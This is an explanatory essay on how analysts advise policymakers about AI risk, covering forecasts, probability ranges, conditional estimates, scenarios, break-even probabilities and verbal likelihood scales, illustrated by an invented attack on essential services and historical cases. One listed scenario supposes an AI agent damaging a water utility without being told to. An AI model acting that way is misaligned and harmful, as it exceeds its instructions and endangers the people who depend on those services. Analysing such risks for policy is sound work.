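# Forecasts, scenarios and conditional estimates in advice to policymakers on AI risk

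## Why officials ask for a forecast and receive scenarios

Ministers, legislators, regulators and other decision-makers must choose a policy on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The analysts who advise them, who may work in government, universities or research institutes, assess the risks but do not choose the policy. Decision-makers usually ask how likely a disaster is and when it might happen. Analysts sometimes reply with a date or a probability, but often they give an estimate that holds only under stated conditions, or describe several ways events could unfold. Both groups have reasons for this mismatch, and some of those reasons are better than others.

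### One question, four answers

Suppose a minister asks whether AI will enable a major attack on essential services by 2030. Someone first has to define the terms. Here, "major" means cutting off power, water or hospital care for 100,000 people for at least a day, and "enable" means the attackers could not have done it without AI. The second definition is hard to apply because nobody can rerun the attack without the AI. The figures in the answers below are invented.

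A *point forecast* is a single date, quantity or probability, such as "15 per cent by the end of 2030". If an analyst predicts an attack in 2029, we can check her forecast at the end of that year. A probability of 15 per cent is harder to prove wrong, because it is compatible with both an attack and no attack. It has to be judged as part of her record over many forecasts. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so about 15 in every 100 events she calls 15 per cent likely should happen. A single outcome still affects her Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an attack as 1 and no attack as 0. Lower scores are better. Her 15 per cent forecast scores 0.0225 if there is no attack and 0.7225 if there is one, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

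A *probability range*, such as "between 5 and 25 per cent", commits the analyst to less than a single probability would. She claims that every set of assumptions she finds credible leads to a figure within that range. Events in 2030 cannot refute this claim, but a critic can, by producing a credible assumption that leads to a figure outside the range. (Events can refute a range for a quantity, as four attacks would refute "between zero and three attacks".) A wider range is safer for the analyst but gives the minister less information.

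A *conditional estimate* holds only if a stated capability, event or policy is in place. For example, an analyst might put the chance of an attack on a utility at 45 per cent if AI agents can break into its control systems without expert help, and at 5 per cent if they cannot. She has not said how likely the capability is to arrive, and if it never does, her 45 per cent figure cannot be tested. To turn her answer into a forecast, a minister also needs a probability for the capability. If she puts it at 25 per cent, her forecast is 0.25 × 45 + 0.75 × 5 = 15 per cent. A second analyst who accepts both conditional figures but puts the capability at 50 per cent would forecast 25 per cent. They disagree only about AI progress, but the minister could not tell that from the two forecasts alone.

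A *scenario* is a coherent description of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. The minister might receive four: defenders get the best tools first and attacks fall; criminals use cheap AI to lock hospital records; a hostile state cuts the power during a crisis; an AI agent damages a water utility without being told to. *Possibility mapping* means setting out such a range without saying how likely each future is, as the UK government did in its scenarios for AI in 2030. The analyst claims that each future could happen and that together they cover the ones worth planning for. A contradiction inside a scenario would show that it was wrong, and a future that resembled none of the four would show that the set was incomplete, but any of the four could happen without proving the analyst wrong.

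### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Current knowledge determines which of these answers an analyst can honestly give. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), by Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, says that analysts assess *risk* by estimating how likely an event is and how severe its effects would be, and that *uncertainty* arises when they cannot estimate one or both reliably. In its example, which is close to the minister's question, we may know that AI systems can help with certain cyber tasks but be unable to say how much more frequent or severe attacks across an economy will become.

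*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the US policy research organisation RAND, locates the disagreement in the model of how the system works, the probabilities that go into it, and the value people put on different outcomes. The minister's advisers may disagree about whether better AI helps attackers more than the engineers who patch the systems, and about how soon the relevant capabilities will arrive. Even if they agreed on both, they could still disagree about how many hospital closures would justify slowing down a useful technology, which no forecast would settle.

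An analyst can still give a number, but a probability based on thousands of insurance claims looks the same on the page as one based on a hunch. The two differ in *analytic confidence*, which is how well supported an estimate is rather than how probable the event is.

### Why decision-makers want one number

On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, convened experts for a forum on long-term AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". In his written remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and did not ask for a probability. But according to sources in the room cited in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), he began by directly asking every participant for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that highly capable AI proves disastrous for humanity. The answers varied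 widely, and some people declined to give one. A participant called it "kind of surreal". Schumer confirmed to Axios that the topic came up but would not give a figure of his own.

Asking each participant for a probability of catastrophe may have been useful. Schumer also said that some participants he had expected to be worried were less so. The question is a quick way to learn who in the room is frightened, but a poor way to learn how likely a catastrophe is, and it is hard to see which bill could have depended on the average answer.

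Other requests for one number come from procedure. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the cost of most bills reported by committees of the US Congress. One of the office's analysts wrote that such an estimate must by its nature be a single number. The economist Charles Manski quotes that remark in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), but finds nothing in the Act that forbids a range. Still, legislators who must check a bill against a spending limit will want one figure.

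Legal tests can be even stricter, because they require a yes or no answer. Decision-makers may ask food-safety scientists to say whether a product is safe without giving a probability. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, points out that "safe" already implies some acceptable level of certainty. The decision-maker is responsible for defining that level, and once it is defined, the scientist can answer yes or no without qualification.

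Officials also have to defend their choices in public. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in an essay subtitled *How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification*, argue that a policymaker who acts on a forecaster's probability should be able to explain it, especially when the policy imposes heavy and uneven burdens. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models. A single figure is easier to announce than a range, and the uncertainty tends to get left out. In *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, a British case study of minimum alcohol pricing, an academic says that nobody expects ministers to announce 40 fewer deaths "plus or minus 35", but would have liked some acknowledgement that the figures came from a model.

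Officials are also short of time or patience. Manski repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, that when an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

### Why analysts hold back

Analysts usually estimate a probability by counting past cases. An insurer, for example, counts accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no reference class exists for human extinction through AI. The minister's question has some precedents, since attackers have shut down hospitals and power grids before, but those attackers did not have the AI systems of 2030. Analysts also lack a track record. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examine forecasts about AI that matches people at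 most economically valuable work, and note that no forecast of its arrival has ever come due. Forecasters who are well calibrated on next year's test scores may not be well calibrated on a vague question about the 2040s.

AI systems also change faster than published assessments can keep up. Four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. The International AI Safety Report, an annual assessment published in January 2025, needed two updates by the end of the year. Between two large surveys of AI researchers held a year apart, the median date by which they expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The wording of the question alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years.

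A forecast can also change what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the progress of computer chips and became a schedule that chip makers felt they had to keep. A warning can instead make the predicted event less likely. If an analyst persuades a minister that an attack is likely, and utilities spend two years fixing their systems, the attack may never come. The analyst will then look like an alarmist and will have difficulty showing that she was not one.

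Experts who give explicit numbers can be blamed and lose status if they are wrong. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, said at a panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that when high-status experts give such numbers, "the best they can do is tie". So experts use phrases like "a distinct possibility", which by Tetlock's account can mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent. The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent was already fighting this habit decades ago.

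Another danger of giving a number is that people will take it literally. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on keeping AI under human control, publicly put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed and explains that, inside a laboratory, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. The public reacted as they would if an aircraft maker's head of safety quoted the same odds before take-off. This was not unreasonable, because the figure itself gave no sign that it was shorthand.

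### Incredible certitude, and the opposite complaint

Manski makes the best-developed case against giving officials the single number they want. Conclusions depend on both assumptions and data, so when the data are fixed, only stronger assumptions can yield stronger conclusions. But the stronger the assumptions, the fewer people have reason to believe them. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. "Incredible certitude" results when an analyst reaches an exact answer by relying on assumptions that are not credible enough to support it.

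The minister's question illustrates the law, because stronger assumptions narrow the answer while the evidence about utilities stays the same. If analysts agree on the two conditional figures, 45 and 5 per cent, and assume nothing about whether the capability will arrive, the probability of an attack lies anywhere between 5 and 45 per cent. If they assume the capability is at most 50 per cent likely to arrive, the range narrows to between 5 and 25 per cent. If they assume its probability is exactly 25 per cent, the answer is 15 per cent.

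Manski's own cases come from ordinary policy. In a 25-page letter in March 2010, the Congressional Budget Office told Congress that health care legislation would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and expressed no uncertainty about that figure. It offered only a "broad range" for the following decade, though the first decade was also hard to predict. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, then announced that the legislation would instead raise deficits by $562 billion. The two estimates differed by $700 billion, and neither came with a margin of error. Each may have followed correctly from its assumptions, but a reader who saw only the totals could choose between them only by party.

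A study by Manski and Daniel Nagin shows the alternative. They asked whether locking up young offenders in Utah made them more likely to reoffend than treating them outside an institution. Without an assumption about how judges chose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions. If judges chose sentences to minimise reoffending, the data implied that confining everyone would increase it. If judges confined only the higher-risk offenders, the data implied that confinement would reduce reoffending. Manski and Nagin published all three results, so an official reading their work can see that the answer depends on how judges choose sentences, which the official could then investigate.

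Another economist once told Manski that the client "needs a point", meaning a single estimate, and *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment*, a paper on health risks, asserts that most policymakers are more comfortable with single, undisputed numbers. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that they are unable to use anything else. Manski answers that most members of the public give sensible probabilities when asked for them in surveys, and he sees no reason to think policymakers less able. British practice supports him. Departments proposing legislation had to state upper and lower bounds for costs and benefits along with a central estimate, and the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as probabilities since 1996. In a later paper, *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), Manski considers possible defences of false precision: that people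 cannot cope with uncertainty, that assuming one future makes decisions simpler, and that a shared figure helps a group to coordinate. He grants these defences some force in limited contexts but rejects false precision as a general practice.

This argument does not justify giving no numbers at all, though analysts sometimes read it that way. Manski's remedy is a range with its assumptions attached, which is much closer to a probability range or a conditional estimate than to four unweighted stories. Another complaint about such stories is that they cannot be wrong, and so do not help anyone set priorities. A minister with money for one programme may have to choose between protecting hospitals from criminals and hardening the grid against a hostile state. If the criminals are ten times as likely to strike, that matters a great deal, and an analyst who declines to say so leaves the judgement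 to the minister, who knows less than she does. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who want extinction probabilities kept out of policy, accept that governments must prioritise, and observe that governments do not worry much about alien invasion. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff warns in *Communicating Uncertainty* (2012) that if experts are too hesitant, other people's overstated claims will push theirs aside.

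Defenders of scenarios reply that governments routinely plan without agreed probabilities. Sarma and colleagues point to defence planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first settling how likely one is, and who pick contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding. Girven describes RAND exercises that ran nine AI crisis scenarios a total of 52 times with policymakers and others. Their stated goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice built on predictions can undermine trust when surprises are certain.

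This reply is fair but incomplete. Calling a scenario "plausible" is itself a rough judgement of probability, made once, when the scenarios are chosen, and often without explanation. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, which is sympathetic to scenarios, concedes that picking a handful to represent many futures can look arbitrary or biased. Plans for Taiwan also compete for money with plans for everything else, so somebody is weighing them, even if the weights are not written down.

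An official can also receive a good probability and still not know what to do. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who is given a 20 per cent chance of some event learns little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. A set of scenarios leaves the same gap unless the analyst works out how each policy would fare in each future. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told the panel at Harvard Kennedy School that researchers often start from the literature and would do better to start from the questions policymakers care about.

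## Working out what the decision needs to know

Karger's advice is hard to follow while the official is still asking "what will happen?", because that question contains no options. An analyst can begin by asking what the official could do about the answer. Suppose the minister who fears an attack on essential services can pay to harden hospital and water networks, pay for a smaller package of repairs, or do nothing. The spending round closes in March. The minister can't get the money back once engineers have replaced the control systems, but could buy the work in stages. The analyst now knows the options, the deadline and how far each choice can be undone, and can look for the fact that would change the choice.

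The information a decision-maker needs also depends on the kind of decision. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of a paper by Fischhoff and Davis describes three groups: people waiting for a signal to act, such as to evacuate before a hurricane; people choosing among fixed options, such as medical treatments; and people who want to learn how something works so that they can create options. A probability is most useful to people waiting for a signal. A minister with no good options yet would benefit more from an explanation of how attackers get into a water utility.

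### A deadline that covered only half the decision

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected about a dozen recruits at Fort Dix, a US army base, and killed one of them. On 10 March a panel of experts met to advise David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control. According to *Sencer Decides* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not argue over those figures at the meeting. One member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

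Sencer then wrote a memorandum that described the situation as "go or no go", with two weeks to decide. Manufacturers did face that deadline, because they had to buy the eggs in which they would grow the vaccine. The deadline did not apply to injecting more than 200 million people, but Sencer had treated manufacture and vaccination as a single decision. The same history recounts in *Ford Announces* that President Gerald Ford heard that a pandemic was "possible" and its probability "unknown". He asked Congress for $135 million to make vaccine for the whole population. No pandemic came, and officials suspended the programme in December after some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

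In the chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have separated the two decisions. They also turn Alexander's question into one any adviser could answer: what evidence would make us change course, when would it have to arrive, and what would we change to? They recommend this question as the nearest substitute for a probability when experts refuse to give one.

Sencer's staff argued against stockpiling because a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, while flu develops within days and air travellers spread it quickly. Sceptical state officials later claimed that they could have planned and finished vaccinations within two months of another outbreak, which might have been too slow. The choice between injecting and stockpiling therefore depended heavily on how fast clinics could vaccinate people compared with how fast flu would spread. A better estimate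 of the chance of a pandemic would not have answered that question, which officials could have investigated in the spring.

Sarma and colleagues sort AI decisions in a similar way. They would base safety measures on what AI systems can do and whether that changes existing risks, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Workforce policy can respond to job losses as they appear. They think investment in innovation should continue whatever anyone believes about timelines, so an official in charge of it has little use for a forecast.

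### What officials say they want

Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, asked people whether they preferred probabilities in words, such as "likely", or in figures, such as "75% chance". Most non-experts preferred figures, while the 41 intelligence analysts split about equally. Most people in both groups found figures more informative. This is decent evidence against vague words, but it does not show that officials will accept only a number, which analysts often assume. Irwin and Mandel did not compare a single figure with a range, and their experts were intelligence analysts, who usually write assessments rather than act on them.

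Writers and readers may want uncertainty expressed differently. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues cite research in which people overwhelmingly preferred to express uncertainty in words. Words feel more natural, and a figure can suggest false precision or expose an error of judgement.

In survey experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This should ease fears that numbers make leaders reckless, although the experiments measured stated support, not real decisions. When the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident.

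The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes mixed public reactions to ranges. Across several studies of environmental health risks, between 25 and 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* responds to the objection that risk managers do not want to hear about uncertainty by stating that "actually many do".

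Evidence from people in office is scarcer. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010) reviewed the British response to a later swine flu and found that ministers were keen to know the likely outcomes as early as possible and expected too much of modellers, who did not yet have enough data. But none of these researchers offered ministers a choice between a single figure and a range, so the belief that ministers insist on a single figure still rests largely on anecdotes like the one about Johnson and the cattle.

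### The break-even probability

An analyst can often use numbers without forecasting anything. Suppose a protective measure costs C. Let p be the chance of harm if nobody takes the measure, L the loss if the harm occurs, and r the share of the chance that the measure removes, so that r = 0.5 means the measure halves it. If the minister does nothing, the expected loss is p × L. If the minister acts, the chance falls to p × (1 − r), and the expected total is p × (1 − r) × L + C. Acting is cheaper when

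p × (1 − r) × L + C < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × r × L > C.

Dividing by r × L gives the *break-even probability*, C ÷ (r × L). A protective measure is worth its cost if the probability of harm is higher than this.

In an invented example, hardening hospital and water networks costs £200 million and halves the chance of an attack that would cost £10 billion between now and the end of 2030. If p is the chance of that attack without hardening, the expected saving is p × £5 billion. Hardening therefore pays if p is above 4 per cent, which is £200 million divided by £5 billion.

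The minister's two analysts forecast 15 and 25 per cent, and without an assumption about AI progress their range was 5 to 45 per cent. These differences don't affect this decision, because even the bottom of the range is above 4 per cent. An analyst therefore needs to show only that p exceeds 4 per cent, which doesn't require a point forecast.

The other numbers need the same scrutiny as p. If hardening removes only a quarter of the chance, the break-even probability doubles to 8 per cent, which is inside the analysts' range, so the minister needs to know more. It might be easier to learn about r than about p, because engineers can hire a team to attack a hardened hospital network and see how far it gets, but nobody can test a hostile state's intentions that way.

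Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, apply the same inequality to measures against a repeat of the hijackings of 11 September 2001. They calculate how likely an attack must be for each measure to be worth its cost, and leave the decision-maker to judge, with expert advice, whether the true probability is higher. Extra barriers to protect the cockpit while its door is open would cost $13.5 million a year, and would be worthwhile if the chance of an otherwise successful attack exceeded 0.5 per cent a year. Arming pilots would be worthwhile above 2 per cent. Air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year and would be worthwhile only if there were more than two such attacks every year. An official can therefore see which budget to question first without a forecast of terrorism. However, the figures cover only one kind of attack, so they leave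 out any benefit marshals provide against other threats.

A measure that passes its break-even test is better than doing nothing, but it may not be the best option. Suppose the engineers also offer the minister a smaller package that costs £60 million and removes 30 per cent of the chance of an attack. It breaks even if the chance of an attack is 2 per cent. Upgrading later to full hardening would cost the remaining £140 million and remove a further 20 per cent of the original chance, so the upgrade breaks even at 7 per cent.

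| Chance of attack | Net benefit of smaller package | Net benefit of full hardening |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £90 million | £50 million |
| 15% | £390 million | £550 million |
| 45% | £1,290 million | £2,050 million |

If p is 5 per cent, full hardening is worth its cost, but the other package is the better purchase. With both packages on offer, the minister needs to know whether p is above 7 per cent. An estimate of "between 5 and 45 per cent" is no longer enough, because it includes values on both sides of 7 per cent.

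### When to wait for more information

Information is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. The analysts' two conditional figures were 45 per cent if AI agents can break into control systems unaided and 5 per cent if they cannot. If the minister's only options are full hardening and nothing, testing whether agents can do this is useless, because both figures are above 4 per cent and would justify full hardening either way. If the smaller package is also an option, the test is useful, because the minister should buy full hardening at 45 per cent and the smaller package at 5 per cent.

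The minister can work out how much to pay for the test. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that agents have the capability, which makes p 15 per cent overall. Without a test, the minister should buy full hardening. If a test shows for certain whether they do, there is a 75 per cent chance that the minister will switch to the smaller package and be £40 million better off (£90 million instead of £50 million). The test is therefore worth at most 0.75 × £40 million, or £30 million.

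Waiting for the test result also reduces protection, because attackers can strike in the meantime. Suppose the test takes six months, and any work the minister delays until then loses a tenth of its protective value. If the minister delays all the work, the expected loss of protection is £67.5 million, more than twice what the test is worth. If the minister buys the smaller package now and delays only the upgrade, the expected loss is £22.5 million, and the test is worth running only if it costs less than the remaining £7.5 million. A slightly longer delay would eliminate that margin.

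People also pay for information that should make no difference to their decision. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* mentions an experiment by Tversky and Shafir in which students who were unsure of a fact would pay to postpone a choice until they knew it. Yet most students who already knew the fact made the same choice whichever way it had turned out. A minister who commissions another review may also be paying to postpone a decision that the findings would not change.

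To advise on whether to wait, an analyst has to say how much an estimate might move before the deadline. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, call this "responsiveness to new information" and treat it as one part of analytic confidence, separate from the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. The minister has a reason to consider waiting if one test could move a 15 per cent estimate to 5 or 45 per cent, but may as well decide now if no study could change the estimate before March.

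Waiting is more valuable when the alternative cannot be undone. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* quotes the economists Arrow and Fisher, who argued that we should reduce the expected benefits of an irreversible decision to reflect the options it closes off. The Ford administration could store vaccine and still inject people later, but it could not undo an injection. Governments can sometimes secure the freedom to change their minds in advance. Hine recounts that as the pandemic faded in Britain in December 2009, officials used a break clause to end one vaccine contract, while ministers had to open negotiations to get out of another.

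This reasoning does not always favour delay, because irreversible harm, such as an attack on a hospital, can happen while the minister waits. A government that permits the open release of a dangerous AI model cannot recall the copies, but forbidding the release may drive away developers who never return. The analyst has to list what becomes impossible under each option, including doing nothing for now.

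### Where expected cost is a poor guide

Much of the disagreement about values becomes disagreement about L. A loss of £10 billion has to include a monetary value for patients' deaths. If one minister values the whole loss at £2.5 billion and another at £40 billion, hardening breaks even at 16 per cent for the first and 1 per cent for the second. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still choose differently, because their values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. The analyst can report both thresholds, but it is the minister's job to choose between them.

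Some people give no weight to one side of the comparison. Reuel Stallones, another member of the 1976 panel, later explained its logic with four boxes, one for each combination of a pandemic or none and a vaccination programme or none. In his view, only a pandemic without a programme did avoidable harm to public health. That amounts to setting C at zero, in which case any chance of a pandemic is enough to justify the programme. This view may also help explain why nobody on the panel pressed for the odds.

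Expected cost also leaves out analytic confidence. Many people think governments should have solid proof before they harm anyone. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of al-Kibar, a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that it was surely part of a weapons programme. But Hayden gave that judgement with low confidence, because analysts had not found the other parts of such a programme. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike. A higher probability estimate probably would not have changed his mind, but finding a plant for extracting plutonium might have.

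Averages are also less suitable for losses that nobody recovers from. Stewart and Mueller explain that governments normally weigh gains and losses at their expected value because they can absorb losses that would ruin an individual. That is a good reason to use p × r × L for a hospital network, but not for the collapse of the state or the extinction of its citizens, which no government could absorb.

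Extinction causes another problem, because L becomes so large that a measure can pass the break-even test at almost any p. If we value each of 8 billion lives at £2 million, the loss is £16,000 trillion. A £200 million measure that removes 1 per cent of the chance of extinction then breaks even when that chance is 1 in 800,000. Nobody can tell 1 in 800,000 from 1 in 8 million for an event with no precedent. A plan to speed up AI research to build better defences could pass the test as easily as a plan to slow it down, so the test doesn't help choose between them.

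This is a reason to distrust the arithmetic when p is tiny, but not a reason to ignore extinction. Hubinger's estimate, at above 10 per cent, was not tiny. If a minister had good reason to believe a figure like that, or even 1 per cent, the measure would easily be worth £200 million, provided it removed 1 per cent of the chance of extinction. The dispute would then be about whether the estimate is credible and whether the measure works.

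### Judging the choice afterwards

*Appropriate action* fits the evidence and the stakes at the time of the decision. If the chance of an attack is 15 per cent, full hardening is appropriate, yet 85 times in 100 there would have been no attack and the minister will appear to have wasted £200 million. If the chance is 1 per cent, spending the money elsewhere is appropriate, but one time in 100 an attack will take the hospitals offline. Anyone who judges these ministers by the outcome alone will usually blame the one who hardened the networks and praise the one who did not, whatever the evidence was. Even the outcome can be disputed. Friedman (2025) notes that the boundary between success and failure in national security is often subjective.

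In 2009 Britain, like the United States in 1976, prepared for a far worse pandemic than it got. Its planners had allowed for between 55,500 and 750,000 deaths, and early reports from Mexico suggested that the virus killed a high proportion of those it infected. By March 2010 there had been 457 known deaths. Hine nevertheless called the response "proportionate and effective", and promised to use hindsight "sparingly". But she criticised the plan for assuming a severe pandemic, and some of those she interviewed felt that officials had at times fitted the response to the plan instead of the virus.

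Hine wanted ministers to choose openly between two approaches, either of which could be appropriate. They could prepare for the high end of the planning range until evidence showed that the virus was milder, which gives the best chance of coping but takes staff away from other patients. Or they could prepare for the outbreak they thought likely and adjust as they learned more, which usually costs less but could leave hospitals overwhelmed if the virus worsened quickly. Her verdict on the response may be a little generous, since many of her interviewees had helped to run it.

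Neustadt and Fineberg are more critical of the American programme. They think that making the vaccine but waiting to use it until officials knew more would have served the country well, even if there had been another outbreak.

If we ignore the outcome, officials can excuse almost anything by saying they could not have known. Most of Ford's aides told Neustadt and Fineberg that some of the programme's troubles, including those with side effects, children's doses and liability insurance, had been unforeseeable. Neustadt and Fineberg disagreed, because there had been signs of each for anyone who looked hard enough. So the evidence "at the time" has to include what officials could have found out with reasonable effort. When there are enough outcomes, they can also show that a department's estimates are bad, for example if it puts the chance of an attack at 4 per cent a year and attacks happen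 every other year.

Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to publish their assumptions before a decision, so that others could check them later. Sencer's vaccination plan relied on one dose being enough for each person and on manufacturers needing no new law to protect them from lawsuits. Both assumptions were in doubt by the summer. But the only doubt Ford had publicly admitted in March was whether a pandemic would come, so he had no grounds for reopening the decision.

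## Stating likelihood in words or numbers

In 1976 President Ford heard that a pandemic was "possible". By then American intelligence analysts had been arguing about that word for 25 years. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for such estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

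In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that he then asked the rest of the board the same question. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, even though they had worked over the sentence together and approved it. Kent began to wonder whether they had really agreed on their office's 28 earlier estimates.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table assigning percentages to five expressions. "Almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, "probable" about 75, "chances about even" about 50, "probably not" about 30 and "almost certainly not" about 7, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points either way. They reserved "possible" for important events that analysts could neither rule out nor put odds on, and wanted analysts to stop writing "serious possibility". Using "possible" this way is possibility mapping on a small scale. Kent warned that readers would stop noticing the word if analysts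 also used it for trivial matters.

Some colleagues laughed at the table. Others, whom Kent called "poets", thought that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that writers on speculative subjects could convey only a general impression. Their best argument was that many readers were poets too, and would miss the exact meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word. Kent conceded this, though he deplored it. Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. When the CIA republished Kent's 1964 essay, its editors noted that his efforts to quantify these judgements "did not prevail".

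In early 1961 the CIA was planning to land a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30 per cent, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. But in their memorandum to the defence secretary, they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The general who drafted it later explained that they had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". President John F. Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, but the invasion failed within days.

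In the memorandum, the chiefs were fairly optimistic about the landing itself, but wrote that ultimate success depended on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and gave no probability for either. Even if they had written "30 per cent", Kennedy would not have known whether the figure assumed an uprising. It is unclear how much their actual phrase misled him. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, when Kennedy discussed the assessment with his closest advisers on 8 February, he concentrated on the fallback plan in case the invasion failed.

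### Official scales and how people read them

Several organisations have since adopted tables like Kent's. The US Director of National Intelligence set out one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which gives the US intelligence agencies' standards for analysis. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has another. The table below gives both, along with the scale Britain's Defence Intelligence was using in 2015. The last column shows the ranges Ho and colleagues derived from how members of the American public understood four of the terms. All figures are percentages.

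| Term | US Directive 203 | UK Defence Intelligence | IPCC | American readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 1–5 | under 10 | – | – |
| Very unlikely | 5–20 | – | under 10 | 0–15 |
| Unlikely | 20–45 | 15–20 | under 33 | 15–40 |
| Even chance | 45–55 | – | – | – |
| Likely | 55–80 | 55–70 | over 66 | 40–75 |
| Very likely | 80–95 | 75–85 | over 90 | 75–100 |
| Almost certain | 95–99 | over 90 | – | – |

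The two intelligence scales give a different range for every term they share, although the two countries exchange intelligence constantly. The British scale also had gaps, so an analyst who thought an event 12 per cent likely had no word for it. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 5 per cent chance counts as both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

Any of these scales could be a poor guide for the minister deciding whether to harden hospital and water networks. An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 15 per cent would call it "very unlikely" under the American directive. Full hardening is the best purchase whenever the chance is above 7 per cent, but a minister who heard that an attack was "very unlikely" might well refuse to spend £200 million on preventing it. Even a minister who knew the scale by heart could not decide, because "very unlikely" covers everything from 5 to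 20 per cent, a range that includes the threshold.

Most readers have not memorised the scale, and printing it next to the text does not help much. Ho and colleagues reanalysed a survey in which people read eight sentences from an IPCC report, with the IPCC's table in front of them, and gave the number they thought each likelihood phrase stood for. Only 27 per cent of British answers and 25 per cent of Australian answers fell inside the official range. People read the extreme phrases as much milder than the IPCC intended. Ho and colleagues also cite Budescu, Por and Broomell, who found that interpretations of climate statements varied with readers' ideology, party and attitude to the environment.

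Ho and colleagues then built a scale from readers' own usage. They asked Americans for the lowest, highest and best number for each phrase, and used the answers to work out how well each probability fitted each phrase on average. They put the boundary between two phrases where the second began to fit better than the first. The scale's ranges captured 50 per cent of the British answers and 45 per cent of the Australian ones. That is nearly double the rate for the IPCC's scale, but about half the readers still had a number outside the range in mind.

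The method also has drawbacks. "Very likely" covers 25 points on the readers' scale and only 10 on the IPCC's, so some of the improvement comes from the wider range. A scientist who is 97 per cent sure has to use the same term as one who is 80 per cent sure. And because the scale has no term for an even chance, "likely" starts at 40 per cent, so it can describe an event that will probably not happen.

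Professionals also depart from the official definitions. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well different probabilities fitted each of eight phrases, built a scale from their answers, and tested it on 27 British analysts. It matched 79 per cent of the British analysts' judgements, compared with 53 per cent for the American scale and 56 per cent for the British scale. For most phrases, the British analysts' understanding was closer to the American scale than to the British one. On average, the Canadians thought "remote chance" best described a probability of 23 per cent, whereas the American directive defines it as 5 per cent or less.

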